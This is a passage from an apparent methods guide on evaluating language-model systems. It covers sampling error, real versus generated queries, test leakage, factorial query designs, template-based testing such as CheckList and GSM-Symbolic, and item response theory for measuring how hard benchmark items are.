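In K-Bench, for example, 22 of the 178 tasks (12.4%) were not solved by any model, according to most judges. The confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 17.2%, and halving its width would take four times as many tasks. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for judges' mistakes or for differences between this product's users and other products' users.

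The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. Kucia and Gawlik's 322 queries came from only 89 students, and a student who writes one vague query may well write several. In that case, the set provides less information than 322 queries from 322 students would, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

When a sample contains no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a sample with no failures would not be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 queries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of queries gives a good approximation of this bound.

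A bound of 1% may be far too loose. A fault that affects 1 query in 10,000 would occur about a hundred times a day in a service that answers a million queries daily. Yet the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The builder would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

A builder who suspects that certain rare queries trigger a fault can collect them deliberately. If 0.39% of queries mention suicidal thoughts, as in the health benchmarks, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about four. Collecting 200 gives a much better estimate of how often the chatbot mishandles them, but the builder then has to keep them separate, or give them less weight, when calculating an overall success rate.

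### Finding a way to score the answers

Real requests rarely come with correct answers, and some, including a few of the students' queries in Kucia and Gawlik's survey, have none that a scorer could use. People building a benchmark can either keep only the requests that are easy to score or keep them all and accept less certain scores.

Lv and colleagues took the first option. Their log contained 450,766 calls to models, from which they made 281 tasks.

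| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Calls to a model | 450,766 |
| Sessions, after grouping calls | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools to use | 76,155 |
| After removing noise and repeated attempts | 40,713 |
| After screening for quality | 6,995 |
| Sessions that a program could score | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

For each task, the researchers rebuilt the files and software the agent would have had when the user made the request. They rewrote the request to make sense on its own, replacing phrases that referred to earlier messages. They then wrote a program to check the outcome, for example by testing whether the agent had created the right file with the right contents. They had to remove tasks that called for taste or judgment. In trial runs, they found ambiguous wording and faulty checks, which they fixed where the original session showed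 what the user had meant.

Because so much filtering could distort the mixture of tasks, Lv and colleagues set the target mixture before screening for quality. Common types of task appear roughly as often as in the logs, while rare types get a minimum number of places. This overrepresents rare types, so they also define a second score, which weights the success rate on each type by that type's share of the logs.

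They then compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions in four respects: the type of task, the number of user messages, the number of tools available and the number of times the agent used them. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It was below 0.05 for all four.

This is a better check than most builders carry out, but it doesn't cover the features that the filtering was most likely to change. The researchers removed or rewrote requests that were vague, called for taste, or relied on earlier messages, and none of the four measures tracks these features. A set could therefore match the logs perfectly on all four measures and still contain only tidy requests. The best of the 14 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks. This score is good evidence of how well the model handles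 requests whose outcome a program can check, but much weaker evidence of how often it would have satisfied the original users.

Brueckner and colleagues kept the untidy requests and had three language models judge the answers against a general rubric. The judges ranked the nine competing models in nearly the same order but disagreed on how good the work was. The strictest judge rated 22.2% of attempts fully successful, and the most lenient rated 48.9% fully successful. No human scored any of the attempts, so nobody knows which judge is closest to a scientist's assessment. The order of the top two models is also doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge that ranked itself first.

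### Publishing, leakage and change over time

Publishing a set of queries lets other people check it and test new models on it. It also makes the queries available as training data, and a model that has seen them may score well from memory. Users' conversations are valuable for training, and *Flipping the Dialogue* used WildChat this way.

In *Generative Benchmarking*, Hong, Troynikov and colleagues found signs of such leakage in nine public datasets for testing search. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents from each dataset and asked it to write a relevant query for each document. In every dataset, some of its queries were identical or nearly identical to the published ones. For English Wikipedia articles, about 12% of the pairs of generated and published queries were this close. Some matches could be coincidence, since a passage about where a film was shot suggests an obvious question,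 but coincidence is less plausible when a long question matches word for word.

Withholding the set reduces this risk, but then outsiders have to trust the builder. Nobody outside Brueckner and colleagues' company can run a new model on K-Bench. The builder also still has to send a private set to the provider of each model it tests, unless it can run the model on its own machines.

Real-query sets also go out of date as people find new uses for models and products change. The usable public data on general chatbot use is older than its dates suggest. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the later months that didn't look like conversation, so it used nothing after August 2024. A benchmark built today from the conversations it kept would describe what people wanted from models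 more than two years ago.

Lv and colleagues planned new releases from later logs to address both problems. When they repeated their procedure on a later period, the mixture of tasks had shifted only slightly. But a benchmark that is both current and precise needs a lot of user traffic. In their study, 11,638 tool-using sessions yielded just 34 tasks, and a score of 50% on 34 tasks has a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 67%.

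### Substitutes for real queries

Benchmark builders often turn to user-style queries when a product is too new to have logs or its owner can't release them. The simplest method is to generate questions from the product's documents. For *chATLAS* (2026), an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, a model is given a passage and writes a question that a student, an experienced analyst or an expert might ask and that the passage answers. The builders automatically check that each question can be answered from the source.

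That check removes a common kind of real query, the kind that no document answers. Hong and colleagues, mainly from the search software company Chroma, examined 693 queries that people had sent to a technical support chatbot. No document contained an answer to 133 of them, about one in five. A set written from documents can't show how a chatbot handles such queries. Hong and colleagues also left them out of their own comparison.

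The comparison tested whether generated queries could substitute for real ones. A model was given a description of the product and some real queries as examples, and it wrote one query for each suitable document. The researchers then tested four embedding models on both sets of queries. Embedding models turn text into numbers so that a search can match it by meaning. Recall@10 is the share of queries for which the right document is among the first ten results. NDCG@10 also gives more credit when that document is nearer the top.

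| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

Ranked by recall, the four models came in the same order on the real and generated queries, so the generated queries alone would have been enough to identify the best model. But every model scored higher on the generated queries, and the gap between the bottom two was only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 on the real queries. Ranked by NDCG, those two models changed places. Hong and colleagues describe the two models' scores as close, which is true on the generated queries but less so on the real ones.

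Queries that the model wrote without examples or a description produced a similar ranking, but their scores were further above those from real queries. Here, the examples and description improved the accuracy of the scores more than the choice of model. These results come from one product. The researchers also gave real queries that resembled no others a weight of only 0.1, so the comparison provides little evidence about unusual requests.

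Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tried to imitate how people behave over a whole conversation. They studied logs and identified three habits that make requests hard for models: users combine several simple requests, leave out information that they gave earlier, and switch between tasks, clarifications and chat. Models then wrote conversations that showed these habits, using real queries as examples. The results were too orderly, so experts rewrote them. For instance, after a question about the weather in Beijing, a simulated user asked about the weather in Shanghai in a full sentence, which an expert changed to "How about Shanghai?"

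WildToolBench takes its users' habits from real use, but not how often those habits occur. Its 1,024 tasks are balanced across four types, and users leave something out in every one of its 256 conversations. A conversation counts as right only if the model completes all four of its tasks, so the finding that none of 57 models got more than 15% of conversations right doesn't mean that users fail 85% of the time. The best model completed 61% of the tasks. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 14% of conversations, which is almost exactly its actual result.

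*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) uses observed habits in a more controlled way. It first generates a conversation in which the user behaves ideally, then changes the user's behavior while keeping the objective the same, much as the four versions of "Timetable?" vary the wording of one request.

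## Building a benchmark from systematically varied queries

The designer of a structured query set usually starts with a suspicion, for example that a university's chatbot misses the right page when students write very short queries. The designer turns the suspicion into factors and levels, decides which combinations to include, writes the queries, checks that each edit changes only what it should, and scores the answers. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the designer to attribute failures to the wrong feature of the queries.

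### Choosing factors and levels

A benchmark can't show whether politeness matters if every query in it is polite, so the designer has to vary each feature being tested. Each level of a feature needs a definition that a second person could apply, such as at most three words for "short" and at least fifteen for "long". The levels should also cover the range found in real queries. Students send one-word queries, so a designer whose shortest level is eight words would miss some of the queries most likely to fail.

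One way to find factors that matter in use is to ask users. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) does this for data agents, which answer questions by searching a company's databases. Co-authors at the software company Hasura interviewed business customers in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and collected queries the customers had put to their own agents. From these, the researchers identified four properties that make queries hard: the answer may be spread over several databases, the same identifier may have different forms in different databases, a needed value may have to be extracted from free text, or the question may require specialist knowledge, such as how to compute a stock's volatility.

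Each query also needed a fixed correct answer. The researchers therefore dropped queries that rely on outside services such as web search, because the results change. They also dropped open-ended questions such as "What should I do to improve my support process?", although customers had asked them.

Ma and colleagues couldn't publish the customers' data either, so they recreated the difficulties in public datasets. In one, they deleted the columns for a book's publisher and publication date and had a model work this information into a free-text field. Of the 47 queries that require finding values in text, a fixed pattern, such as a number followed by the word "stars", is enough to find the values in 31. The researchers admit that their changes are stylized and that real company data is messier. An agent that spots the pattern gets credit for a skill that may not carry over to that data.

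*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) uses a model's judgment instead of interviews to build WildAgtEval, a benchmark for agents that call functions to do things like play a film or track a parcel. The researchers listed eight complications that occur in working software, such as odd formatting rules and advertisements mixed into search results. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how likely each complication was to affect a given function in real use, and kept the likeliest pairs. This produced 60 scenarios, which can combine into about 32,000 configurations. The ratings exclude implausible pairs, such as a light switch that returns sponsored results. But they don't come from usage logs, so they don't show how often an agent would meet any of these complications.

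### Deciding which combinations to include

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Suppose that the chatbot's designer writes many requests in each of the four ways used for "Timetable?", and that the search step finds the right page this often:

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 80% |
| Long | 60% | 80% |

The main effect of a factor is the change in accuracy from one of its levels to the other, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Precision raises accuracy by 40 points on short queries and 20 points on long ones, so its main effect is 30 points. Length raises accuracy by 20 points on vague queries and does not change it on precise ones, so its main effect is 10 points.

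Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the interaction is 40 minus 20, or 20 points, though some analysts halve this figure. The 10-point main effect of length doesn't describe either kind of query, and a university that told all its students to write longer queries would be giving useless advice to those whose queries are already precise. For this reason, *Mind the instructions* (2023), a study of prompt wording, interprets main effects directly only where factors don't interact.

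Definitions of interaction differ once there are more than two factors. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies the format, persona and urgency of programming prompts at three levels each, which makes 27 combinations. It adds up the effects of the three changes made separately and compares the total with the effect of making them together. The gap combines interactions between pairs of factors with any that require all three. Some gaps may also arise because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If two changes would each raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, adding their effects predicts 120%, so the combined result must fall short and will be counted as an interaction.

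Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so ten such factors make 1,024. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) observes that classical factorial experiments typically use no more than four factors. Sending a thousand queries to a model costs little, but someone has to write and check queries for every cell. The RAG competition entry had too few questions for its design, with 200 spread over 64 cells, or about three per cell.

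A fractional design includes only a chosen part of the combinations. Suppose that the designer adds politeness as a third factor but can afford only four of the eight cells:

| Length | Precision | Politeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Precise | Polite | 80% |
| Long | Vague | Curt | 60% |
| Short | Precise | Curt | 80% |
| Short | Vague | Polite | 40% |

The plan looks balanced because each level appears twice and every pair of levels from different factors appears once. The accuracies come from the earlier table, so politeness has no effect. Yet the polite cells average 60% and the curt ones 70%, so the designer would conclude that politeness lowers accuracy by 10 points. The difference comes from the interaction between length and precision, which these four cells can't separate from an effect of politeness.

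Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations is safer. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five optional features of the way small language models are built and trained, using 16 of the 32 combinations. The researchers chose the 16 so that single effects and pairwise interactions can be separated from one another and are mixed only with interactions among three or more features. Those interactions are often small, though the same 16 runs can't confirm it. The design would work equally well for five features of a query. An incomplete design can also be uneven. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports 167 configurations of a RAG system with between one and seven runs per cell, which is still enough to estimate every main effect and pairwise interaction, though some only imprecisely.

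Ma and colleagues' benchmark isn't factorial, even though its designers induced each property deliberately. All 54 queries involve several databases, so the benchmark can't show how much difficulty that adds. Mismatched identifiers occur in 26 queries and buried values in 47, and every query has at least one of the two, so 19 have both, 28 have only buried values and 7 have only mismatched identifiers. Those seven are too few for a reliable comparison, and they all come from one dataset, about sales and customer relations, so anything unusual about it would affect the result. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% of the queries correctly on a single attempt, which is good evidence that the mixture is hard but doesn't show which property makes it hard.

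WildAgtEval varies complications one at a time. It gives the agent a correct record of the conversation so far, then compares the agent's next function calls with and without the complication. The table shows average accuracy for ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Complication | Without it | With it | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information in results | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 |
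| Special formatting rules | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 |
| Functions that are easy to confuse | 48.0% | 43.4% | 4.6 |
| Notices attached to results | 75.3% | 73.4% | 1.9 |

*Beyond Perfect APIs* reports the largest fall as 27.3%, which is roughly the 12.8-point drop divided by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score gives 21.4%. The starting scores differ because each complication affects different functions, so the functions may explain part of the difference between rows.

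The researchers also added complications on top of one another over whole conversations, and performance fell by 34.3% on average and by as much as 63.2% for one model. In these runs, the agent's own earlier calls stayed in the conversation, so one mistake could lead to the next. The larger fall may come from these accumulated mistakes, from complications that make each other worse, or just from the greater number of complications. Separating these explanations would take a factorial comparison, but the researchers ran only a handful of the 32,000 possible configurations.

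Some cells shouldn't be filled. Nobody can write a one-word query that states the year, the subject and the semester. Other combinations are possible but absurd, such as "Timetable?" followed by three lines of thanks, and Brunswik's objection to factorial designs applies to them. A designer can leave out both kinds and treat the design as incomplete. If the absurd queries stay in, they should at least not count toward a score meant to describe students.

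### Writing the queries from templates

A template is a sentence with slots, each with a list of words that can fill it. A program can use the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" to generate "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the flight" and every other combination of the listed words. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method built around such templates, along with software that suggests words for the slots.

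CheckList's users plan their tests as a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, and the columns are three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple queries with known answers. Invariance tests make an edit that shouldn't change the output, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint. Directional tests make an edit that should either move the output in a particular direction or leave it unchanged. If someone adds "You are lame" to a message to an airline, a system that rates sentiment shouldn't rate the message as more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, so the researchers could apply them to real tweets.

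"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports tests of commercial sentiment systems on sentences like "The food is not poor", which should be classified as positive or neutral. Microsoft's system failed 18.8% of them, Google's 54.2% and Amazon's 29.4%. BERT, a research model trained on movie reviews, was right on 91.5% of natural review sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Natural sentences probably contain other words that reveal the sentiment, so a model can do well on them without handling the negation. The test sentences are built from templates that leave those words out.

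A failure in one row of the grid can still have a cause other than the capability that row tests. BERT failed 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which are listed under negation and should be labeled neutral. It also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences with no negation in them, so most of these failures are explained by its training data, which had only positive and negative labels.

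To find out whether the method helps people, the researchers gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth investigating, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. These figures are rough because each group had only six people, but they suggest that knowing what to look for helped more than being able to generate thousands of sentences.

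An older objection to test sets of this kind is that they don't resemble real text. Ribeiro and colleagues answer that their edits can start from real text, which is a fair defense of two of the three kinds of test but not of sentences such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff." The commercial systems failed nearly all of these, which may indicate a serious weakness, but few passengers write like that, and the failure rate also depends on which words the designer put in the slots. Using a model to write the queries makes them less repetitive, though they may favor models related to the one that wrote them.

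### Why pairs are efficient

A minimal pair consists of two queries that differ in one feature. Suppose that a designer takes 200 different requests and writes a second version of each with a spelling mistake. The results are:

| | Varied version right | Varied version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 130 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 30 |

The system gets 160 of the originals right (80%) and 140 of the varied versions (70%). To find the standard error of this 10-point fall, score each pair −1 if only the varied version fails, +1 if only the original fails, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (10 − 30)/200 = −0.10. The mean of the squared scores is 40/200 = 0.20, and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The standard error is therefore

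√(0.19/200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

If the designer had used 200 unrelated requests for each version, the variances of the two sets would simply add up. An item that a system gets right with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the originals and 0.21 for the varied versions, so the standard error would be

√((0.16 + 0.21)/200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points.

Pairing the queries narrows the 95% interval for the fall from about 2–18 points to about 4–16 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 390 queries in each set, instead of 200, to be as precise.

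Some requests are hard however they are spelled. In an unpaired comparison, one set may happen to contain more hard requests than the other, which adds uncertainty. Pairing reduces this uncertainty because both versions make the same request, so its difficulty largely cancels out. This works only if the model tends to succeed on both versions or fail on both.

Pairs that share a request add less information, just as several queries from one student do. With five edits of each of 40 requests, the true standard error would probably be larger than 3.1 points.

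### Checking what each edit changes

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, built *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) from 100 word problems in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics questions. They turned each problem into a template with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each, for 5,000 questions in total. Further templates added one or two clauses that require more calculation. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. The study was much discussed, and the arguments that followed were mostly about whether the edits had changed more than they should.

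| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Scores also varied among the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. The researchers suggested that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

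Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has variance N × p × (1 − p). For 100 questions and p = 0.8, the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4 questions, so scores from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable.

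Mirzadeh and colleagues responded that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so any variation in performance counts against the models. This standard is reasonable when only the names change, but less reasonable when the numbers change, because people who understand a problem still make arithmetic mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that, on their critics' assumptions, the drop in performance from the original questions is not statistically significant.

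Ivanova and colleagues point out that one template also uses larger numbers than the original question, which has 14 bouncy balls, while the template draws the number from 85 to 200. They estimate that this change would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting that question's arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points. The model's total drop was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was under one point. These estimates are all based on a single template.

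Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the full set and confirmed that its numbers are larger than the originals. They retested 20 of the 25 models with an analysis that allows each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one problem aren't 50 independent problems. Clark made a similar complaint about experiments on a few chosen words. Only eight models showed a significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. The designers had meant to vary the surface of the question, but they also varied the difficulty of the arithmetic.

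The evidence for the largest falls in accuracy, which came from adding supposedly irrelevant clauses, is weaker. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. One rejected clause was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the points total. The large fall reappeared when all the clauses were included, but with the 117 alone, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

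Better models can't be the whole explanation, because the fall also disappeared for the 2024 version of GPT-4o. In many of the questions, the edit had apparently changed the right answer while the answer key stayed the same. However, a second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though the fall was still indistinguishable from zero. Some of the clauses in Apple's published examples also look irrelevant. In one example, five of the kiwis that someone picks are smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracts them from the total. The 2024 models probably made some real mistakes, but nobody can say how many until Apple releases its clauses.

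WildAgtEval handled this more carefully. Its designers updated the correct answer when a complication changed what the agent should do, and they ran Claude Sonnet 4 on the tasks to find valid solutions they hadn't intended.

Questions made from templates can also end up in training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, made from 50 separate templates. Its score rose slightly on test questions with one added clause but fell on those with two. Training on a benchmark's style of question may therefore raise a model's score without improving the model.

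### Scoring and averaging the answers

A factor's effect can show up in one score and not in another. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) words each of the 256 forms of the classical syllogism in four ways, which gives 1,024 items. Models had to decide whether the statements were consistent and draw a diagram to show it. GPT-5 decided correctly on 99.6% of the items with ordinary words and 100% of those with long strings of random symbols. But about a tenth of its correct decisions on the random symbols came with a wrong explanation.

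The smaller GPT-5-nano decided correctly on 97.7% of the items with ordinary words, but got both the decision and the explanation right on only 62.5%. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026), a later report on these tests, says the model got both right on 89.4% of statements with double words. Scoring only the decisions could have shown an improvement of at most 2.3 points from the change of wording, and would have missed the 27-point improvement in getting both right.

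The last step is to combine the cells into a single score, and most designers average them. The four cells of the chatbot example average 65%. If 70% of students' queries were short and vague, and the other three kinds made up 10% each, the chatbot would find the right page for only 50% of all queries. If someone has counted the real queries of each kind, weighting the cells by those counts can correct the score. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026), which tests 48 combinations of system settings, avoids the problem by stating that its combinations are not a sample and that its results are not meant to generalize to a population.

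Equal weights can arise even without a factorial design. Ma and colleagues average their results within each of 12 datasets and then across them, so each query in a dataset of two counts six and a half times as much as each query in a dataset of 13. Weighting all 54 queries equally would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 38% to about 42%. Neither figure estimates how often the agent would satisfy Hasura's customers, because the interviews established what makes their queries hard but not how common each difficulty is.

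## Measuring how hard the queries are

Benchmark designers often label their queries easy, medium or hard. The label may record how hard the designer meant a query to be, how often systems fail on it, or how hard it looks to people. These three often differ, so readers learn little from a claim that a benchmark is difficult unless the designer says which one the label records.

### Intended, observed and judged difficulty

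Designers set a query's intended difficulty by counting something such as reasoning steps, constraints or missing details, and assuming that more of it makes the query harder. Observed difficulty is the share of attempts that fail. Judged difficulty is how hard the query seems to people who read it. A designer who counts reasoning steps would call the query "Timetable?" easy, even though a chatbot may well fail on it.

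The number of reasoning steps in a question predicts failure poorly in at least one benchmark. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulations. Annotators labeled each question easy, medium or hard by its number of reasoning steps, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models.

Other difficulty scales work better on average. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its buttons and menus, has four tiers of intended difficulty. Agents that read a text outline of the page passed 87.7% of the easiest tasks and 71.4% of the hardest. For agents that worked from a screenshot, the pass rate fell more, from 83.0% to 49.5%. The features behind the tiers also differ in how well they predict failure. How precise an action had to be correlated with failure at 0.44, but how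 much the agent had to disambiguate correlated at only 0.09.

Attempts to make queries harder can also fail. *CoDiQ* (2026), which has models write increasingly difficult questions, reports 12,916 that came out easier than intended, often because the model had simplified a constraint or used smaller numbers. Even more of the failed questions were unsolvable. An unsolvable question has a failure rate of 100%, but that rate doesn't measure the ability of the systems that fail it.

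Observed difficulty is limited because it depends on which systems were tested. *DARE* (2026), which predicts how hard tasks will be for AI agents, found that failure rates fell as agents improved, but the order of the tasks hardly changed (the rank correlation between earlier and later agents was 0.921, where 1 means an identical order). A 40% failure rate therefore indicates a different level of difficulty for each generation of agents.

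People's judgments can match observed difficulty if the models are varied enough. For *RankLLM* (2026), 20 people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Failure data from models of many sizes matched their consensus on 90% of the pairs. Data from models of similar size matched it on only 38.6% to 64.3%, perhaps because such models tend to fail on the same questions, which leaves many pairs tied.

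The questions people judge to be hard may also differ from the ones they get wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to predict the difficulty of questions from medical licensing, English and college admission exams. Tests on real students had already established how hard each question was. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, and 0.13 on the medical questions. The questions that the models got wrong predicted what students found hard even less well.

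Some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", which the models missed over 92% of the time. A difference in format can also make a task harder for models than for people. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models with the error rates of a national cohort of Korean students, but many of the students had multiple-choice questions, while the models had to write a short answer.

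### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of whoever takes it. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The symbol a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates models of slightly different ability. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

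Suppose a model with ability θ = 1 answers two items, both with discrimination a = 1. The first has difficulty b = 0, so θ − b = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The second has difficulty b = 2, so θ − b = −1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability is 1/3.72, or about 27%. An item of difficulty 1 would give exactly 50%, because an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. If a were 2, the probabilities for the first two items would be about 88% and 12%.

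Failure rates mislead because they depend on the models' ability as well as the item's difficulty. Under the formula, models of ability −1 fail an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time, and models of ability 1 fail an item of difficulty 2 equally often. From the failure rates alone, the two items would seem equally hard.

Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so a program estimates them from a table of which models got which items right, searching for the values that make those results most probable. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, often the average ability of the models tested, so a difficulty of 2 in one analysis may not be the same as a difficulty of 2 in another.

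The method also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that every model gets right. The lower the difficulty is set, the better the formula fits, so the best estimate is minus infinity unless the analyst adds an assumption about which values are plausible. The 22 K-Bench tasks that no model solved have the opposite problem: the results show that they were too hard for these models, but not by how much.

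### When models have different strengths

The formula assumes that one ability explains all the answers, and that a model with more of it is more likely to succeed on every item. It also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, language models can violate this last assumption even though they don't remember one item when they answer the next. For example, if a chatbot's index lacks the scholarships page, the chatbot will fail every question about scholarships, however able it is otherwise.

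*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where the assumption of a single ability fails. It analyzes the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects, so no single ranking of ability can make both results likely.

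Some of these differences have little to do with the subject of the question. Two other models had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous edits to names, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. For these models, moving the correct answer to a different letter could make the same question easier or harder.

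Luo and colleagues extend the formula by giving every model and every item a position on a map. The farther apart a model and an item are, the lower the predicted chance of success. On this map, the 250 items of a navigation task split into two clusters, the 145 whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". When the researchers removed the estimated effect of preferences for "Yes" or "No" from the scores, two models that had been 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

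A single ability summarizes results on many benchmarks fairly well. In the data that *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyzes, one underlying factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation in results, and at most two more are distinguishable from chance. That is enough to rank models roughly, but a university can't assume that a query of difficulty 2 will be hard for whichever chatbot it buys.

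### From shorter benchmarks to better diagnosis

By 2021, researchers were using item response theory to find benchmark items that no longer separated language models. Later work used it to test models with fewer questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used results from 395 models to choose 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. They could estimate a new model's score on the full test from its answers to these 100, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They used the data to choose how many abilities to model, up to 15, rather than assuming a single one.

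In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks, with 28,632 items in total, to less than 3% of that size. They could still reconstruct each benchmark's original score with a typical error of 1.24 points.

Both projects predict the score on an existing benchmark, so if that benchmark doesn't resemble real use, the short version won't either. Maia Polo and colleagues also expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and for models much more capable than those used to choose the items. They recommend choosing the items again from time to time.

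Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used the theory to examine the benchmarks themselves. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks to estimate the abilities of models and the properties of items. It adds two numbers to the formula:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The guessing rate c is the chance that even a very weak model succeeds, which would be about 25% on a question with four options. The feasibility d is the highest chance of success that any model can have. A low d may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Real queries can also have a low d, since about one in five of the support queries that Hong and colleagues examined had no document that answered them. A simpler formula would treat such queries as extremely difficult rather than impossible to answer by search.

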